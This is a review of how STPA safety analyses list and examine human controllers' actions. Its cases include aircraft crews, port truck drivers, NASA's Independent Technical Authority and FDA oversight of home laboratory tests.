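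For class 1, the analysts ask why the controller would make this decision. Thomas's generic controller model resembles France's but adds the controller's responsibilities, its current state or mode, and its other inputs. The responsibilities may be fixed in the design, assigned during operation, or "adaptive", meaning that the controller develops and changes them as needed. Adaptive responsibilities are the closest the scheme comes to an operator who takes on a job that nobody assigned, such as a nurse who starts checking a colleague's doses. In Thomas's procedure, though, analysts consider a responsibility as a possible cause of a UCA that is already in the table.

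Classes 3 and 4 are more useful for finding unlisted actions, because analysts define them by what happens to the process, regardless of who causes it. For example, if one UCA is that the door controller does not close the train doors before departure, the reversed form of class 4 is that the doors receive the close command but stay open. An analyst who asks why has a good chance of thinking of an obstruction, and perhaps of the guard who wedges a door open with a boot. Analysts can therefore find an unlisted action if its effect matches that of a UCA in the table.

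Thomas reports that the scheme has found previously overlooked scenarios in every trial, including catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification and flaws that would have caused large outages of online services about a week later. He also reports that the scheme has more rules to teach and that it is unclear whether the analysis takes longer. Thomas developed the scheme himself, though the trials include work by the US Army, Google and Qualcomm. A second analysis of a system by almost any method is likely to find something, so a fair comparison would also repeat the old procedure for the same length of time. The most striking discoveries concern equipment and software, so they are weak evidence about human operators.

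### Longer lists or better reasons

The extensions mostly add ways to explain why UCAs occur. France and Thomas both start with a UCA and work back to its causes, and Harrington, whose guidance is for analysts without human factors training, also focuses on causal scenarios. If an action is missing from the UCA table, analysts have no UCA whose causes they can trace. For example, even a complete explanation of why drivers fail to brake will not reveal that some drivers climb into the back seat.

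Still, analysts looking for the reasons behind a UCA sometimes find other actions the operator could take. Green and colleagues, for example, prompt analysts to consider what else the driver could do. Their own answer, that the driver disables the parking system, is an ordinary use of the controls. But a driver who sees a shopping trolley behind the car might also get out to move it, or send a passenger. This would explain the original UCA, not braking, but it would also create a new hazard, because someone would be standing behind a car that is parking itself. The five steps do not include going back to add such an action to the UCA table, so each analyst decides whether to include it.

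Thomas's procedure does include such an instruction for one kind of case. If a controller acts unsafely because of another controller's unsafe command, analysts must record that command as a UCA and analyse it in the same way. Suppose a train driver departs with someone in the doorway because the guard signalled to go, although the door light correctly showed that the door was blocked. The guard's signal then gets its own row, even if nobody had listed it before. This step adds only actions that reach a controller already in the diagram, so it would miss a guard who does something dangerous without involving anyone else.

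Analysts can also add an action simply because they have learned that people do it. In his 2018 slides, Thomas examines an electronic gear selector. His diagram shows only one driver command, a request for a gear, but the UCA beside it is that the driver exits the vehicle when it is not in Park. This danger was already well known, so Thomas did not need a model of the driver's mind to find it.

Thornberry's affordance category is the most likely exception to the pattern, because his "new instances of specific unsafe control actions" could be new commands. The phrase more naturally refers to new circumstances in which a known unsafe action could occur. For example, a cockpit display might still prompt the pilot to begin the passing manoeuvre after the clearance has expired. The pilot would give the same command as before, but would have another reason for giving it at the wrong time.

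Analysts could make more use of affordances by using them to find actions that the operator's responsibilities don't require. When affordance is a causal category, analysts start from a UCA and ask what in the cockpit prompts the pilot to act that way. They could also start from the cockpit and ask what each handle, screen and circuit breaker prompts a pilot to do. This search would be long but feasible, because a cockpit has a limited number of parts.

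It would be incomplete, because what a person can do with an object depends on the person as well as the object. Only a pilot who had practised steering with the throttles could do so in McCormick's DC-10, so an analyst would need to know the crew's skills as well as the cockpit.

### Truck drivers at a closed terminal

*Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations* (Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten, 2021) is a practical test of France's method by outside users. It uses STPA to study why many truck drivers at a busy Dutch port ignore diversion signs, and what to do about it. When a container terminal closes, for example because of high winds, waiting trucks can block the road to other terminals. Port managers put up signs that send drivers to a holding area, but many head for the closed terminal anyway, and the road layout makes it impossible to force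 them to divert.

They identified 92 UCAs for the truck drivers, their employers, the police, parking staff and others. They then used France's prompts to write more than 400 loss scenarios and proposed 29 measures to address them. For a driver who goes to a closed terminal, the scenarios include not noticing the signs, getting lost on the way to the holding area, and hearing from other drivers that trucks can still get in. Some drivers may also doubt that the holding area is the quickest way into the terminal once it reopens, and a guaranteed place in the queue might persuade them where a clearer sign would not.

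One of the 92 UCAs is that a driver uses social media to tell other drivers to go to the closed terminal, a task no port assigns its drivers. This UCA is in the table because, at the second step, the analysts modelled how drivers really communicate and included social media in the control structure as a channel between them. That step lengthened the list of actions. France's prompts came later and did not contribute to this UCA.

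Phillips and colleagues value France's method because it uses STPA's own terms and engineers can understand it, but they make two criticisms. First, its three main questions (how the operator chose the action, what the operator believed, and where those beliefs came from) overlap so much that answering one often answers the others. Second, they doubt that people choose actions through anything like an internal algorithm, and they note that France herself recognised that an algorithm cannot explain human decisions. They think people in complex systems often proceed by trial and error, adjusting their strategy as they see what brings them closer to their goals.

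As an alternative, they wrote prompts based on a model of cognition by John Flach and Fred Voorhorst, in which affordances are central. Analysts ask what the person is trying to achieve, how the person sees the system, and what the surroundings offer for reaching the goal. Applied to the driver heading for a closed terminal, these prompts produced a varied set of possible actions. A driver might:

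- go to the gate just to see whether it is really closed
- drive on to find out how close a truck can get
- call colleagues or managers to find a way round the problem
- stop on the way to eat or rest
- try to rearrange the delivery
- try to persuade the terminal's managers to let the truck in first when it reopens

Drivers do these things to get a delivery made, and some go well beyond choosing between the terminal and the holding area. The prompts uncovered these actions because they direct the analyst to start from the driver's goal and consider what could serve it. This supports the idea that affordances can help analysts add to the list of actions as well as explain it.

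The evidence is limited. Phillips and colleagues tried the new prompts on a single UCA, after they had already analysed it with France's, so some of the gain may come from thinking about the same driver twice. Their information came from documents and three interviews with two representatives of port management. They had not yet interviewed the people who make the decisions, though they intended to, so their account of the drivers' actions was still largely work-as-imagined.

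They also used the new actions only to explain further why drivers go to a closed terminal. They could have taken each action back to the third step and analyzed it separately. For example, if a driver persuades a manager to let the truck in first, everyone waiting in the holding area learns that drivers who ignore the signs can get in first.

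## Published analyses of pilots, drivers and plant operators

Analysts list the control actions before they model how the operator thinks, and finished analyses show what those lists contain. Six published analyses put a front-line operator in the controller's position and give enough detail to show what that person can do. Leveson and Thomas provide three in the handbook's appendices: a flight crew using the wheel brakes, astronauts capturing a cargo spacecraft at the International Space Station, and flight crews and air traffic controllers carrying out the In-Trail Procedure. Thomas's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (2020) adds two teaching examples, a pilot flying an approach and a driver using adaptive cruise control. The longest is Stoll's master's thesis, *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (2020), which analyses the launch of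 a German Aerospace Center (DLR) high-altitude platform.

The aircraft takes off from the top of a moving car. A Safety Pilot on the ground steers the aircraft by sight with a remote control while a driver steers the car. Once the aircraft is flying, the Safety Pilot hands it over to a Remote Pilot, who controls it through the onboard automation. A Flight Director orders the start and can terminate the flight.

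These six analyses are a convenience sample, not a systematic review. The sample favours analyses that print their lists, and five of the six come from people who developed or teach STPA. The sources do not give totals, so the figures below come from counting the printed entries.

| Human controller | Control actions listed | Where the list came from | Level of abstraction | UCAs | Any entry for an action outside the design? |
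|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight crew, wheel brakes | 5 | Crew responsibilities | Pedal or switch | 24 | No |
| Space station crew, cargo ship | 3 | Commands used in the capture | Two commands and one task | 16 | No |
| Flight crew, In-Trail Procedure | 1 | Control structure of the procedure | Manoeuvre | No table | No |
| DLR Safety Pilot | 8 | Responsibilities and existing design | Task | 51 | One, named as an example |
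| DLR start vehicle driver | 2 | Responsibilities and existing design | Task | 23 | No |
| DLR Remote Pilot | 9 | Responsibilities and existing design | Command | 31 | One, in a loss scenario |
| DLR Flight Director | 3 | Responsibilities and existing design | Command | 11 | No |
| Pilot flying an approach | 3 and "Etc." | Effects on the aircraft | Manoeuvre | Examples only | No |
| Driver, adaptive cruise control | 11 | Pedals, wheel, gear lever and buttons | Pedal or button | Examples only | No |

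### What the counts measure

The number of UCAs is a poor measure of how much of an operator's behaviour an analysis covers. Stoll analysed the launch in two parts, with 27 UCAs for the Safety Pilot before takeoff and 24 after. Many are near copies of each other, such as the pilot not controlling the aircraft's attitude (its pitch, roll and yaw), controlling it too little or too much, or stopping control of it. If Stoll had treated the launch as a single phase, the analysis would have had perhaps half as many entries but still covered all eight actions.

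In their brake tables, Leveson and Thomas list 13 UCAs for a single command of the Autobrake computer and eight for the crew's use of the pedals. The computer can do far less than a pilot, but the analysts thought of more situations in which its command matters, such as after takeoff, when it locks the wheels before the landing gear retracts. The crew's 24 entries also include two that barely differ. In one, the crew powers off the brake controller when Autobrake is needed, and in the other, they do so when it is needed or about to be used.

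The number of control actions is more informative, but it depends on who counts as a controller. Of the 121 UCAs in the DLR analysis, 117 belong to people and four to the automation, all four of which involve it acting on the aircraft when it should not. The Flight Test Engineer, who monitors critical readings and warns the Flight Director and the Remote Pilot, has none. Stoll treats the engineer as a sensor because somebody else decides how to respond to the warnings. This is correct under the operating rules, since the Flight Director can order the start even if a health report is missing.

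But all three work in one room, where they can see and hear each other. If the engineer shouts "Stop!", the shout is effectively a command, and the others would probably obey. The table of unsafe control actions has no row for it. An analyst could still find it in the fourth step, because the diagram shows the engineer's warnings as feedback, and asking what happens when that feedback is wrong may bring a false alarm to mind.

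An analysis can also list an action without examining it. Two of the Remote Pilot's nine actions are setting waypoints and setting flight parameters, and every cell for both is marked "N/A". A wrong waypoint is harmless while the car is still rolling, but it could send the aircraft out of its assigned airspace once the Remote Pilot takes over and switches the automation to waypoint mode. Dividing an operation into phases makes the table easier to fill in, but also makes it easier to overlook an action that takes effect in a later phase.

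### A list by pedal and switch

The wheel brake table is the clearest example of a list of actions written at the level of the controls. The crew can brake with the pedals, arm or disarm Autobrake, and power the brake controller on or off. Because these actions are concrete, the table's entries are too. Braking before touchdown can lock the wheels and burst a tyre. Braking for too long can leave the aircraft standing on a runway in use. Arming Autobrake at too high a setting for the runway conditions can injure passengers.

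Suppose the nosewheel steering has failed and the pilot steers by pressing one brake pedal harder than the other, as pilots normally do on the ground in some light aircraft. The table has entries for too little pedal pressure and too much, but none for uneven pressure, because it treats the two pedals as one command. The third step could have revealed this gap, since Leveson and Thomas consider asymmetrical braking by the brake computer. They did not ask the same question about the crew, whose pedals make uneven braking just as possible.

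In 2012 a Tupolev airliner touched down in Moscow softly, a little later than usual and in a crosswind. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not register the landing, so the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and, with little runway left, quickly commanded high engine power to stop sooner. Instead, the engines drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment. Leveson and Thomas use the case to show that an accident can happen without a broken part. It also shows a limit of their brake table, which has no row for commanding thrust because thrust isn't a wheel brake.

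An analysis of the whole aircraft would include a table for the engines, and its third step would then produce a relevant UCA: the crew commands high thrust during the landing roll while the reversers are stowed. The brake analysis alone could identify this action only in the fourth step, if an analyst asked why the aircraft might not slow down even though the crew was braking, since engine thrust is one possible reason. Engineers divide an aircraft into subsystems to keep each team's work manageable, but a pilot who is running out of runway will try any control that might stop the aircraft, whichever subsystem it belongs to.

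The space station table lists crew actions at two levels of detail. Ordering the approaching cargo ship to abort and ordering it into free drift, so that it stops manoeuvring, are single commands. Capturing the ship is a whole task, and it accounts for seven of the 16 UCAs. One of these is capturing with too much or too little movement, which could knock the ship onto a collision course. That entry would also cover the danger if an astronaut tried to nudge a slowly turning ship into a better position, although nobody had listed nudging. The broader label covers more here because the danger comes from the movement, whatever the astronaut intended.

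### A list by task

In the DLR analysis, Stoll refined eight system-level hazards, turned them into constraints and assigned 34 responsibilities to five human controllers, 16 of them to the Safety Pilot, before listing control actions. While assigning responsibilities, before the UCA tables existed, Stoll found that nobody was responsible for checking that the aircraft still responded to control. Stoll then derived control actions from the responsibilities and added those already in the design. Some responsibilities have no matching action. For example, the Safety Pilot must watch the aircraft's height by eye, but watching does not act on anything, so it reappears only in the fourth step, as an influence on the pilot's decisions.

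The pilot's first listed action is simply "attitude". In practice this means moving levers on a remote control, as Stoll points out. Before takeoff it has six UCAs. The pilot:

- does not control the attitude
- controls it too little or too much
- leaves the aircraft badly placed for the next phase
- reacts too late when the car accelerates
- reacts too late when outside forces act on the aircraft
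- stops controlling it

These rows cover almost anything a person could do wrong with the levers, but they don't show what the pilot's hands are doing. Stoll notes that the pilot may need both hands for the remote control and another for the radio to the driver. Both actions are listed, but the pilot might be unable to do them at the same time. A more detailed diagram would show this conflict and would also add actions, such as turning the remote control on.

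The Safety Pilot learns what the aircraft is doing only by looking at it, so in poor light the pilot might plausibly walk closer. Walking has no interface, and a list of levers and switches would not include it. The analysis covers it in the third step because the analyst began with the hazard. One refined hazard is that the aircraft and car come too close to the Safety Pilot, so the analyst made staying off the runway a responsibility and "position" a control action. The UCAs for "position" are that the pilot is not in the assigned place or leaves it.

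The radio is harder to analyze. Stoll considers a Safety Pilot who tells the driver to accelerate harder, which is not one of the three commands the design gives the Safety Pilot for the driver (start, abort and collision avoidance). Stoll states that the third step of STPA cannot identify an unsafe action that a person adds to the design. The fourth step should find it through the controller who receives the instruction. An analyst who asks why the driver might accelerate too hard could answer that the Safety Pilot told the driver to.

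This reasoning is sound, but the written procedure does not quite follow it. Under the heading for unsafe input from another controller in the fourth step's template, Stoll repeats the handbook's advice that analysts can find such input in the previous step, when they identify the other controller's UCAs. But according to the thesis, that step cannot include an action from outside the design. Stoll also works through the fourth step for only one control action, the Safety Pilot's attitude control, as an example. The analysis therefore does not cover the driver's reasons for accelerating, and the instruction to go faster remains an illustration.

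The idea succeeds once in the part that Stoll worked through. The thesis gives nine scenarios for the UCA in which the Safety Pilot does not control the attitude before takeoff, and in one of them the Remote Pilot says that there is no need to. None of the Remote Pilot's nine listed actions is an instruction of this kind. Stoll found it through a question taken from France's extension, about how the Safety Pilot might have formed a false belief. The question was designed to explain one person's UCA, but it led to an unlisted action by someone else. The extensions can therefore help more in finding actions missing from the list than their place in the procedure suggests, provided that the unlisted action reaches another person whose beliefs the analysts examine.

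The thesis proposes training the Safety Pilot to ignore invalid commands. For the radio instruction, it proposes training both people not to give or follow commands that the design does not include. This is reasonable for a short, rehearsed launch, but it would be a poor rule if the Safety Pilot saw a danger that the three permitted commands could not express.

### Two lists for one cockpit

Thomas's slides contain two lists for the same kind of work, and the crash of Asiana Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013 illustrates the difference between them. The aircraft, a Boeing 777, was starting to overshoot its descent path. The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, and the autothrottle switched to a mode in which it did not adjust thrust. Following standard practice, the pilot asked a colleague to switch off both pilots' flight directors, which are cockpit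 aids that show how to steer. The colleague replied "okay", but one flight director stayed on. With the autopilot disconnected, switching off both would have made the autothrottle active again. Instead the engines remained at idle while the pilot raised the nose to slow the descent, and the aircraft hit a sea wall.

The UCA that Thomas examines, in which the pilot commands nose up at low airspeed, follows directly from the short list for the pilot flying (pitch, throttle, roll and "Etc."). The flight director switch is not on this list. It appears in the fourth step, where the pilot falsely believes that both switches are off because the pilot had no information about the state of the colleague's switch.

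The second list is a diagram of the flight deck, with about seven commands to the automation, including the flight director switch, and about seven things that the pilots move directly, from the throttles to the landing gear. With this list, analysts would reach the switch in the third step, as a UCA in which the other pilot leaves a flight director on. They would also have to fill in many cells unrelated to the accident. Thomas calls brute force a bad approach to complex systems and prefers to start with broad actions. The Asiana case supports this, since the short list also led to the switch. It did so only because the analysis continued to the fourth step and the accident had already shown that the switch mattered.

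Another of Thomas's cases shows the danger of taking the list from procedures. In 1979 American Airlines Flight 191, a DC-10, lost its left engine on takeoff from Chicago. The pilot followed the standard procedure for a lost engine, raising the nose and slowing to 153 knots. But the damage had also made the left wing's slats retract, raising that wing's stalling speed from 124 to 159 knots. The aircraft rolled and crashed, killing 271 people. Twelve other pilots later flew the same situation in a simulator, and none could prevent the crash. If the action had been listed as "carry out the engine-out procedure", many analysts would have looked only for crews that failed to do it. Thomas's UCA is that the pilot slows below the stalling speed, which is unsafe whether or not a procedure requires it.

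In the slides, this UCA comes from asking which of the pilot's actions could make the aircraft stall. The UCA table works in the opposite direction, starting from a listed action. Starting from the hazard lets analysts name actions that are not on the list, much as the DLR analysis arrived at the pilot's position, but they still have to think of those actions.

### Ships, factories and control rooms

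Analysts can work out much of what an operator can do from the controls of existing equipment, but they have less to go on when a ship hasn't been built. *A framework to model the STPA hierarchical control structure* addresses this for an autonomous ship by drawing on current shipping operations and the experience of seafarers. When the framework was applied, the seafarers' information proved essential for first describing what the ship would have to do. Seafarers can tell analysts what crews do when equipment fails or the manual doesn't help, but they know this from ships with people on board. Someone in a control centre on shore can't walk down to the engine room, and may invent substitutes that no seafarer has had reason to try.

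*Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships* (2026) examines remotely operated ships that still have seafarers on board. It combines STPA with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, a scheme from military aviation that sorts the human causes of accidents into levels, from an operator's unsafe acts up to organisational influences. The scheme has a category for deliberate violations, so analysts who use it must at least consider an operator who knowingly breaks a rule. But like most extensions to the human model, the scheme mainly helps analysts identify causes.

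In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas describe an eight-member team that analysed a new automated manufacturing process in three weeks, using about 300 hours of work in total. The whole group met only twice, for less than three hours each time. The facilitator, a master's student who knew STPA but little about the process, held the other meetings with individual experts or small groups, and these added the detailed control actions. The team covered integration, engineering, operations and maintenance, but all its members were leads or subject experts, and someone who runs the machines on a night shift might have given a different list of control actions.

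The choice of participants also affects which UCAs stay in the analysis. Leveson and Thomas warn that a system's designers can be defensive and may argue that a UCA is impossible and should be removed. They recommend including testers, who are used to looking for problems that others have missed. This advice is especially useful for unusual operator actions, because people can easily object that "nobody would do that", which is hard to disprove in a meeting.

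None of the analyses in the table covers an operator in a nuclear or chemical control room, which is the most serious gap in the sample. The handbook lists hazards for a nuclear plant but no operator commands. The hazards include the reactor getting too hot and the reactor shutting down, which stops electricity production. Operators could therefore commit a UCA by failing to give a manual shutdown command when the reactor is overheating, or by giving one when nothing is wrong. Those UCAs are easy to write, but it would be more revealing to analyze an operator who phones a colleague elsewhere in the plant and asks for a valve to be opened by hand, because that request would not pass through any switch in the control room.

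### How much is due to the interface

A pedal, lever or switch limits what an operator can do through it, but a voice channel can carry any sentence. The DLR table has 22 control actions for the Safety Pilot, driver, Remote Pilot and Flight Director. Nine pass through equipment, 12 are spoken, and one is the Safety Pilot's position. The launch procedure and training, rather than equipment, restrict the spoken actions to a fixed set of commands. The In-Trail Procedure analysis defines control actions even more loosely. Its air traffic controllers give "flight instructions", a label wide enough for almost anything a controller might say to a crew.

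Most of the other omissions resulted from the analysts' choices. They missed uneven pedal pressure because they had merged two pedals, engine thrust because of where they drew the system boundary, and the flight director switch because of the level of detail. All three involve controls that any pilot could identify, and analysts can repair such gaps by refining a label or widening the scope. Spoken actions need different treatment because no list of commands can cover everything people can say. For these, it is more useful to start from what the person receiving the message might be persuaded to do, as the DLR scenarios do for the Safety Pilot.

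Analysts have good reason to keep their lists short. Stoll wrote nine scenarios for one UCA of the Safety Pilot, and 14 more for ways the attitude command might not take effect properly. At nine scenarios each, the 121 UCAs would require more than a thousand, for a single launch and at a level of detail that still leaves out the levers. The thesis says it is unclear whether STPA would remain practical down to the level of individual parts, and makes the level of detail depend on how confident the engineers are that they understand the system. Engineers can more easily justify that confidence for a remote control than for its operator.

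## Published analyses of managers, regulators and clinicians

The launch crew of the solar aircraft could say anything over the radio, but their procedure limited them to a handful of commands. Managers, regulators and doctors have no such procedure. Regulators issue rules, managers approve designs and doctors treat patients, and whether these actions are safe depends mostly on the content of the rule, design or treatment. Analysts can name such actions in two or three words, but specifying when one would be unsafe is much harder.

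### An independent authority at NASA

Investigators blamed the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia partly on a safety programme that was not independent of the shuttle's programme manager. NASA responded by creating an Independent Technical Authority (ITA), led by the agency's chief engineer, to control technical standards and any exceptions to them. Leveson describes how a group at MIT analysed the new organisation while NASA was introducing it. The group defined the hazard as unsafe decision-making that leads to an accident, rather than as a physical state of a spacecraft.

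The group began with the safety requirements for the whole system and looked up who was responsible for each. One requirement was that NASA must establish, enforce and maintain state-of-the-art safety standards that protect astronauts, the workforce and the public. Five parts of the organisation shared it:

- The chief engineer develops and maintains the standards.
- Discipline warrant holders, to whom the chief engineer delegates authority over a technical field, approve new standards in that field.
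- Trusted agents represent the warrant holders on standards committees.
- A technical standards programme coordinates with the warrant holders.
- The headquarters safety office writes general process standards, such as how to carry out a hazard analysis.

This mapping exposed gaps and overlaps before anyone had written a UCA. Engineers were supposed to raise concerns through the warrant holders, but they had no channel for complaints about the warrant holders themselves. Nobody was responsible for training engineers and managers to use hazard analyses in their decisions. The ITA and the safety office divided the work on standards so unclearly that each might leave a task to the other, or the two might issue conflicting standards. This kind of check suits open-ended jobs because analysts can find a gap, such as the missing complaints channel, without knowing what anyone will decide.

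The group then refined the responsibilities into control actions. The chief engineer could develop and maintain standards, establish or approve the technical requirements for projects, and approve changes and exceptions to those requirements. Leveson's list ends with "Etc.", as does Thomas's list for a pilot. An analyst could fill in much of the pilot's "Etc." by looking around the cockpit, but has no similar place to find everything a chief engineer might decide.

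Applied to the ITA as a whole, STPA's questions gave four general risks:

1. The chief engineer or warrant holders make or approve unsafe decisions.
2. They disallow safe decisions, for example by being so cautious that they undermine NASA's goals and lose support.
3. They take too long to decide, which reduces their influence and their support.
4. They make good decisions that have too little effect on how NASA designs, builds and operates its systems.

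The fourth risk is that a safe decision does not take effect, which the later handbook would treat as a loss scenario. Listing it at the start makes sense for an organisation like this, because its decisions protect people only if others follow them.

"Unsafe decisions" is too general to act on, so the group asked the same questions about each control action. They found that NASA might fail to create standards, create inadequate ones, let them weaken under outside pressure, or fail to update them as the environment changes. For the warrant holder who approves exceptions (waivers), the risks included approving an unsafe waiver, approving designs without checking them against the safety requirements, and taking so long that engineers start to work around the approval.

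The entry "inadequate standards and requirements are created" is harder to check than anything in the wheel brake table. Anyone with the flight data can tell whether a crew braked before touchdown. To tell whether a standard is inadequate, a reviewer has to judge what an adequate one would contain, because the entry doesn't specify this. The system requirement states the purpose, which is to protect people, but a standard's failure to do so may become obvious only after an accident. The entry is still useful because it shows NASA that someone has to review the content of its standards.

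Another of the warrant holder's risks is that waivers become routine, even though each one might look reasonable on its own. STPA's questions are each about one command, so they don't naturally lead analysts to patterns across many decisions. The analysts had good reason to think of this pattern because, according to Leveson, risk had built up slowly before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, while the absence of accidents made people more confident.

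The group identified several reasons a warrant holder might approve an unsafe waiver, including wrong information, poor training, pressure from the programme, lack of management support and too little time. All of these could apply to a waiver for a heat shield or a fuel valve, so analysts can find causes, and recommend better information or more time, without knowing what the waiver is about.

The MIT group identified about 250 risks. NASA's risk experts, working independently, interviewed stakeholders, held meetings and identified about 100, all of which were also on the MIT list. Leveson attributes a small part of the difference to the MIT group including more controllers, such as Congress and the White House. She grants that nobody can tell whether NASA's experts missed the other risks or considered and dropped them. Many of the 250 were closely related, because people with similar roles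 have similar risks. The comparison is good evidence that the structured method is thorough, but it does not show that the additional risks were important.

To make the list manageable, the group sorted the risks into those NASA should assess immediately, those it could assess later, and those that ordinary processes such as inspections could control. The first category included whether people at NASA supported the ITA, since it could not survive without their support. The second included whether NASA could find good successors to the warrant holders.

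### Judging a decision by how people make it

The handbook's advice on organisations relies even less on tables of unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas use the example of a company whose engineering projects run late and over budget. Analysts first interview managers, engineers and, if possible, customers. They promise anonymity and ask simple questions that let people steer the conversation. They use the answers to write cultural principles, such as that technical decisions are better when they are independent of a project's schedule and budget. They then turn the principles into requirements and examine which parts of the organisation are supposed to meet each one and where they fall short. A full STPA causal analysis is optional, for cases where the reason for a weakness isn't clear.

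Interviews can uncover actions that nobody would derive from a list of duties. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with a made-up company whose problems, they say, are common in industry. Its project managers skip milestone reviews because they assume the next phase will cover them. The company delegates risk analysis to new engineers who lack the experience to do it well, and managers reward heroic efforts to rescue projects that careful planning would have kept out of trouble.

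Some of their requirements have the same weakness as "inadequate standards". A company must encourage "appropriate" risk taking, for instance, and must "properly" resource its risk management. Other requirements are easier to check:

- Someone other than the project manager must decide whether a project has passed a milestone.
- Milestone reviews must include a quality and safety analysis.
- Engineers must have an independent path for raising technical risks.

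An auditor could check all three without knowing whether any particular decision was right. They govern who decides, what information that person has and who can object, while leaving the decision itself open. This is a sensible way to control decisions too varied to list, but it can't guarantee good ones, because an independent reviewer with a thorough safety analysis may still approve a bad design. Leveson and Thomas add that independence tends to fade, so they suggest monitoring it with leading indicators, warning signs that an assumption behind the organisation's design no longer holds.

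They also find that analysts may need to split a broad managerial action into narrower ones before they can explain it. A company may neglect to identify certain risks for one reason and fail to make contingency plans for a different reason. If analysts group both under "manage risk", they may find the cause of one and assume they have also explained the other.

### Regulating tests that people use at home

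Harrington's main case is the US system for over-the-counter laboratory tests, such as home tests for COVID-19, pregnancy and blood glucose. She extends an earlier STPA study by a team that included Leveson. Her control structure has seven types of controller, from the federal government down to the patient, and 21 control actions in total. Four of these belong to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which creates regulations, approves tests, orders manufacturers to take corrective action, and carries out audits.

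A care provider has only two control actions, providing treatment and recommending a test. A patient has five, one of which is interpreting the result. Interpreting a result does not act on anything, so it would not count as a control action under the rule Stoll applied to the Safety Pilot's watching. Including it lets Harrington write a UCA for a patient who reads an invalid result as valid.

The FDA's four actions produce 23 UCAs, 15 of which were not in the original study. Twelve of the 15 belong to two actions that Harrington added, creating regulations and carrying out audits, so most of the increase came from a longer list of control actions. The other three concern the content of the FDA's decisions: it approves a test that does not meet its standards, approves a test that people can't use safely, or orders a correction that is too weak to solve the problem.

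One of her entries for regulations is that they are "insufficient to manage safety effectively", which is as vague as NASA's "inadequate standards". Most of the others are much better, because they compare the regulation with something outside it:

| Controller and action | Unsafe version | What a reviewer would compare |
|---|---|---|
| NASA chief engineer: develop standards | The standards are inadequate | Nothing specified |
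| NASA warrant holder: approve waivers | The waiver is unsafe | Nothing specified |
| FDA: create regulations | They conflict with another agency's | The two sets of rules |
| FDA: create regulations | No home test can meet them | The rules and the available tests |
| FDA: create regulations | They take more work to administer than the resources allow | The workload and the FDA's resources |
| FDA: approve tests | The test does not conform to standards | The test and the standards |
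| Clinician: provide treatment | The treatment does not match the patient's condition | The treatment and the diagnosis |

Reviewers can apply these comparisons to a regulation that no analyst foresaw, since they need only the regulation and what it is compared with. However, STPA has no procedure for generating the comparisons. Its four questions cover every case of whether, when and for how long a controller acts, but analysts have to work out for themselves how a regulation's content could be wrong.

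Harrington's entry on regulations that motivate companies to behave unsafely is harder to apply because it depends on how people will react. Elsewhere she describes a real case from healthcare. An insurer stopped paying for the extra care that patients needed after something went wrong in hospital, hoping to encourage the hospital to do better. The hospital made up the lost income by treating more patients without adding staff or equipment, and the number of adverse events rose. To foresee this, a reviewer would have had to predict what the hospital would do about its budget, as well as read the policy.

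### An audit without a duration

Audits show how much an analysis depends on how analysts define an action. Harrington treats an audit as something the FDA either does or does not do, so it can't last too long or stop too soon. She leaves incomplete audits to later steps of the analysis. But the case study lists an audit that is insufficient to find faulty manufacturing processes as a UCA, under "providing causes hazard".

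That is a reasonable place for it, but treating an audit as an action without duration leaves out the useful question of whether it ended too soon. Audits take time, and an inspector can leave before seeing the production line that matters. A manager would learn much more from "The FDA ends the audit before inspecting every production line" than from "the audit is insufficient". The cell for audits at the wrong time is also empty, although an audit after thousands of faulty tests have gone on sale is plainly too late. Analysts who treat a long activity as a single event lose two of STPA's most helpful questions, about timing and duration, and have to rely on an adjective such as "insufficient".

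### Who decides what counts as good care

Harrington's project originally defined one hazard as patients receiving "insufficient care". Physicians objected that this could include a patient who dies of an untreatable disease, so the team changed the wording to care below "the acceptable standard of care", which physicians understood as care that does not follow current medical guidance.

This solves a problem that the NASA analysis left open. When doctors choose between treatments that the analysts never listed, the medical profession has guidelines, textbooks and expert opinion for judging the choice. STPA analysts can refer to that standard without reproducing it. The solution works less well where guidance is missing or disputed, as it may be early in an outbreak of a new disease. A chief engineer who writes the standards has even less to rely on, because there may be no higher standard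 for judging them.

### Goals, modes and 113 prompts

Harrington adapts Thomas's generic controller model to people in three ways, to help analysts explain the behaviour of managers and regulators. The process model becomes a mental model, which experience keeps changing. Interpretation becomes information processing, because people can't attend to everything they receive. A current goal replaces the machine's current state.

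A machine's state, or mode, determines how it responds to an input. For example, pressing "start" on a defibrillator delivers a shock in emergency mode but not in tutorial mode. Harrington argues that people have no useful equivalent, since their only real states are conscious and unconscious, and that their goals determine how they respond instead. Two clinicians with the same patient and the same information may choose different treatments if one wants to reduce costs and the other wants to keep a good relationship with a drug company.

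This change is especially useful for actions with open content, such as "provide treatment", because the clinician's goal helps explain which treatment they choose. But goals are harder to list than modes, because engineers design a machine's modes and can document them, while a hospital administrator may want to prevent accidents, increase profits and impress a superior all at once.

She derives 113 scenario templates from this model, with blanks for the controller, the action and the information. The templates follow Thomas's four classes of loss scenario. Of these, 46 cover reasons a controller with correct information might still act unsafely, 33 cover misleading or missing information, and 34 cover safe decisions that don't take effect. In one template, a controller ignores information because the incentives seem to reward something else. Analysts fill in the blanks, ask experts whether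 the result is plausible in their system, and develop the plausible ones into full scenarios.

Harrington tests the templates on one UCA (3.4), in which the FDA is too late in ordering a manufacturer to take corrective action after a home test has given a series of wrong results. The original study had six scenarios for this UCA, and her templates led to 11 more.

The original six all concern information that the FDA lacks. Patients don't know where to report problems, for example, or the FDA filters out genuine reports while trying to block false ones from rival companies. Several of the new scenarios cover similar ground, and both studies point out that patients often can't tell whether a test worked. But three of the new ones explain why the FDA might be late even if it had good information:

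- The federal government has encouraged it to approve more devices and be less punitive, so it concentrates on approvals.
- The government has told it not to act, and the FDA fears that objecting would endanger its other work.
- The Department of Justice has to approve the corrective action and rejects the first proposal.

Better reporting by patients would not fix any of these problems. Like France's question about a driver who sees the obstacle but still does not brake, the templates are most valuable when they make analysts look for causes other than missing information.

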